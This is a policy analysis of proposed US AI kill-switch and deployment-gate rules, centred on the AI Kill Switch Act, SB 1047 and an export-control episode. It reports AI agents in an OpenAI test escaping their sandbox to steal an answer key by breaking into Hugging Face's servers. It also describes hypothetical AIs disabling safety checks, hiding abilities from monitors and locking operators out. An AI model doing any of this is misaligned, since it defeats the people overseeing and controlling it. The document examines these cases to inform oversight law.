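In June 2026, the United States had no law for stopping the release of an AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and got the model to find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. The department then restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

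The government did not publish the legal basis. According to Lawfare, the department most likely relied on a rule that treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the US as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without first seeking public comment.

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme", since the administration also asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. It could hold back a release as a licensing requirement would, but it lacked most of the parts of a deployment gate. Developers did not know in advance what would trigger an order or what evidence would lift one. The episode is a good argument for writing a procedure into law, even for people who would rather the government rarely used it, because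 a government without a statutory gate may still block a release using whatever other powers it has.

### Why a gate at release comes too late

A gate at public release also does nothing about harm a model causes before release. This happened at OpenAI in July, during a cybersecurity test that Lieu (2026) describes in *AI is already too powerful*. The test ran in a "sandbox", a sealed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out, looked for the answer key online, and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get it. They carried out tens of thousands of actions and exchanged messages about vulnerabilities and successful attacks.

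Roll Call reports that the attack involved a model OpenAI had not yet released, so a release gate would not have applied to it. An approval scheme might have made such an accident more likely, because regulators would want the kind of test that went wrong. OpenAI said that it "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation" to measure their hacking ability. A law that requires more such tests needs to regulate test conditions as well as results.

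Legislators could put conditions at several earlier points:

- Before a test that invites a model to attack computers, the developer shows that the test environment has no route to the internet.
- Before employees use a new model on the company's own code and passwords, the developer shows that it can detect and stop unauthorised actions.
- Before release, the developer shows that the safeguards also work against outside users who try to defeat them.

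A large developer runs too many internal tests for a regulator to approve each one. A standing rule for test environments, with unannounced audits, would be more practical. The rule could require that a model be unable to get outside the test environment and leave the network design to the developer. Auditors would also need logs, because nobody outside the company can otherwise tell when internal use began.

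### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The text in U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu's office published, is a draft from ten days earlier. It would make large AI companies keep the technical ability to do four things:

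1. stop a model from answering requests
2. cut off users' access to it
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
4. shut the model down

The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 90 days. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling (slowing) a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. The sponsors describe throttling as a basic duty, but the draft requires the department only to consider it.

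The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices. A company has duties only if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers would be exempt.

Because the threshold is in dollars, the amount of computation it corresponds to changes with prices, without an amendment. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $100 million pays for 50 million chip-hours. At a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, that is about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the rental price halves, the same money pays for about 1.4 × 10^26. This exempts more of the models that fall behind the frontier, but it also exempts models that reach a dangerous capability for less than $100 million.

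Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", of which the draft has four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

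After consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence about such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. Either maximum would exceed the daily revenue of a company with the minimum $500 million a year, which is about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earns $20 billion a year from a model, or about $55 million a day, would lose more revenue by obeying a full shutdown order than it would pay in fines for defying it. The two amounts are equal at yearly revenue of $7.3 billion, or somewhat more after counting what the company saves by not running the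 model. For the largest developers, the main threat is therefore a court order, which the department could ask the attorney general to seek.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, since House Democrats, who will hold the majority, have elected him caucus chair.

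### A capability without a design

Like the wiretapping law CALEA, the AI Kill Switch Act would require a capability and leave the design to the company. One developer might cut the network connection to a group of servers, while another might revoke the credentials that its agents need. CISA would publish voluntary standards, but the draft allows 180 days for these and only 90 for the binding rules. Companies might therefore have to plan for compliance before they have any guidance.

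This is a performance standard that an inspector could test fairly easily. A regulator could announce a drill and time how long the company takes to stop a model on a small part of its service. The draft requires an audit after an emergency order but no drill beforehand, so the department might not discover that a switch doesn't work until an emergency. The department could fix this in its rules by setting a maximum shutdown time, without requiring a particular kind of switch.

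California nearly adopted a similar duty two years earlier. SB 1047, the stricter forerunner of SB 53, differed from the federal bill in several ways:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than $100 million in computing costs |
| When the switch must exist | Before training starts | When federal rules require it |
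| What it must stop | Training, and all copies the developer controls | Use of the model; "shut down" has no definition |
| Internal use | Covered, except for training and reasonable evaluation | Not covered unless the model is also on offer to others |
| Who can force a shutdown | A court | The Secretary of Homeland Security |

SB 1047 also contained a gate that barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it internally beyond the exceptions in the table, if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that gate would probably not have applied to OpenAI's July test, because the test was an evaluation. But OpenAI would still have needed a working shutdown switch, because that duty began before training.

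In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The shutdown idea survived the veto, and in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to require a kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting proposals, published in November, would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026).

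### Who gives the order

A rule that leaves the design of a shutdown switch open still leaves the question of how the switch would be used. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified.

Lieu would have the Secretary of Homeland Security decide on a shutdown. A company that shuts down its own system loses customers and helps its rivals, which is one reason not to leave the decision to the company. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial.

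But governments have their own interests, and an official in a dispute with a company could be tempted to find an incident. Earlier in 2026 the administration tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a move that Lawfare calls legally dubious. The draft provides some protection by giving the company 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department then has five days to answer, after which silence counts as refusal. The order stays in force during this time. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, and the department must send Congress a report. A wrongful order could still do a lot of damage in its first week, and the draft provides no compensation.

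Supporters cite polling that, according to Lieu's office, found 86% of voters want companies to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. That finding reflects support for making companies install a switch, but voters may feel differently about which official should control it.

### What the order shuts off

A model that runs in many data centres and acts through other companies' software has no single off switch. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) sort the options by the level at which someone intervenes. An AI company can block a user's account, a network operator can block one or more internet addresses, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. A different party may have technical control at each level. Before giving an order, officials would have to find out where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who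 can do that, and how to check that it worked.

The AI Kill Switch Act puts duties only on companies that operate the covered systems, which may be enough when the developer also controls the servers. Vermeer told Hall that local action could be enough for the incidents so far, since "you literally unplug a cable", but that stopping a system everywhere would be almost impossible.

Narrow shutdown controls are already on sale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs, so an agent that keeps running can do less harm.

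*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could cut off a rogue AI's electricity both quickly and lawfully. They would first have to find the hardware. Backup generators might then keep it running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent cases when the grid connection failed. If a company refused to cooperate, officials would realistically have to go to court. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who decides and neglecting how to carry out the decision. That criticism applies to the federal bill, which lets the Secretary order a shutdown but gives utilities and network operators no instructions.

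Critics also fear the switch itself could be dangerous. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article, argues that the mandate would threaten critical infrastructure. The comparison is only partly fair, because the company, not the government, would control the switch and carry out the order. But stolen staff credentials would still be a danger, as they would with a kill switch built into chips. Another opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with an AI that has locked its operators out of its servers by changing the passwords. A switch that runs through those servers would then be useless, so the rules should require one that the model cannot reach.

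### When an order is justified

Lieu describes a graduated response, with restrictions first and a shutdown only if lesser measures would not be enough. Under the draft, an order must be "proportionate" to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but the Secretary does not have to try milder measures first.

In another respect, the draft is too narrow. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack and the improvised export order against Anthropic, but as drafted it might not have applied to either. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast points out, and the attack began inside a test. Lawyers could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents left the sandbox, but a company would argue the opposite.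 The Secretary can act only after one of four kinds of incident has occurred, and the reported facts of the Anthropic case, in which researchers had found a weakness, include none of them.

The department must update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so it could extend the bill to more of them. The draft gives it no similar power over the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove the exception for tests. SB 53 and the EU AI Act have exceptions that may cover the same kind of accident. Legislators evidently wanted to avoid punishing developers for finding dangers in the laboratory, which is reasonable. They could protect honest testing by exempting what a model does inside the test environment and applying the law as soon as the model affects someone else's computer.

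Better monitoring would probably have done more to stop the July attack than a legal power to shut systems down, because nobody can use that power against an incident they haven't noticed.

### Models that anyone can download

Shutdown controls are much less effective once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy, remove its safeguards and run it offline. Lieu compares the bill to regulators' powers to recall contaminated food and unsafe cars. A model that runs only on the developer's servers is easier to recall than a car, because the company can stop serving it to everyone at once. No comparable recall exists for downloaded weights, since the developer may not know who has them.

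Officials could still ask hosting platforms to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model for customers. These steps would keep most casual users from using the model, but would barely affect a criminal group or a foreign government with its own chips. SB 1047 reflected this limit by applying its shutdown requirement only to copies the developer controlled.

The federal draft is less clear. It covers companies that offer a system through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". A firm that only publishes weights for download could argue that it does none of these, while a large cloud company that sells access to the same model might be covered. When the department updates the definitions, it must consider how developers make weights available. Lieu's case for urgency, quoted in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office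 of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), concerns "advanced closed-weight models".

A deployment gate is more valuable than a shutdown control for open-weight models because publishing weights is irreversible. A developer that discovers a problem in a hosted model a week after release can withdraw it, so a modest test beforehand may be enough. Publishing weights justifies requiring stronger evidence of safety and perhaps a period of hosted use first, so that the developer could learn how people misuse the model while it can still shut the model down.

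### Definitions that cover too much

Deployment gates and shutdown controls both depend on a description of the dangerous system or event, and legislators can easily make that description too broad. In the draft Kill Switch Act, an accident must cause 10 deaths or $100 million in damage to count as harmful conduct, but loss of control has no minimum level of harm. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent turns off a safety check because it slows the work down. The programmer turns the check back on five minutes later. Altering a safety restriction without permission is one of the draft's examples of loss of control, so the company may still have to report the event to the department.

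If a service ran ten million agent sessions a day and something like this happened in one of every 100,000, the company would have to file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. Officials would struggle to find the serious ones. The draft excuses trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but it still requires companies to report trivial incidents.

The same mistake has worse consequences in a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the magazine Reason (2026) objected that the bill covers systems people already use.

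Reason, a libertarian magazine, would oppose most bans, but its objection points to a real difficulty. To stop a dangerous system before it exists, legislators have to describe its early signs, and ordinary products may share them. A hypothetical trait such as "the ability to carry out long tasks without human supervision" might describe a system on its way to escaping human control, but it also describes an agent that spends a night updating a company's accounts. If the law adds enough detail to exclude the accounting agent, developers may be able to design around the law.

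In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Its aim is easier to defend, but the ban is still hard to define because developers already use models to write code and run experiments for later models. Lawmakers would need to specify how much of that work people must still do, and inspectors would need a way to measure it.

A broad list of traits is safer as a trigger for closer examination than as the definition of a crime. If developers had to notify a regulator and do further testing when a model had a listed trait, the maker of a harmless agent with that trait would spend some time and money. Under a ban, the maker would have to withdraw the agent until Congress corrected the definition.
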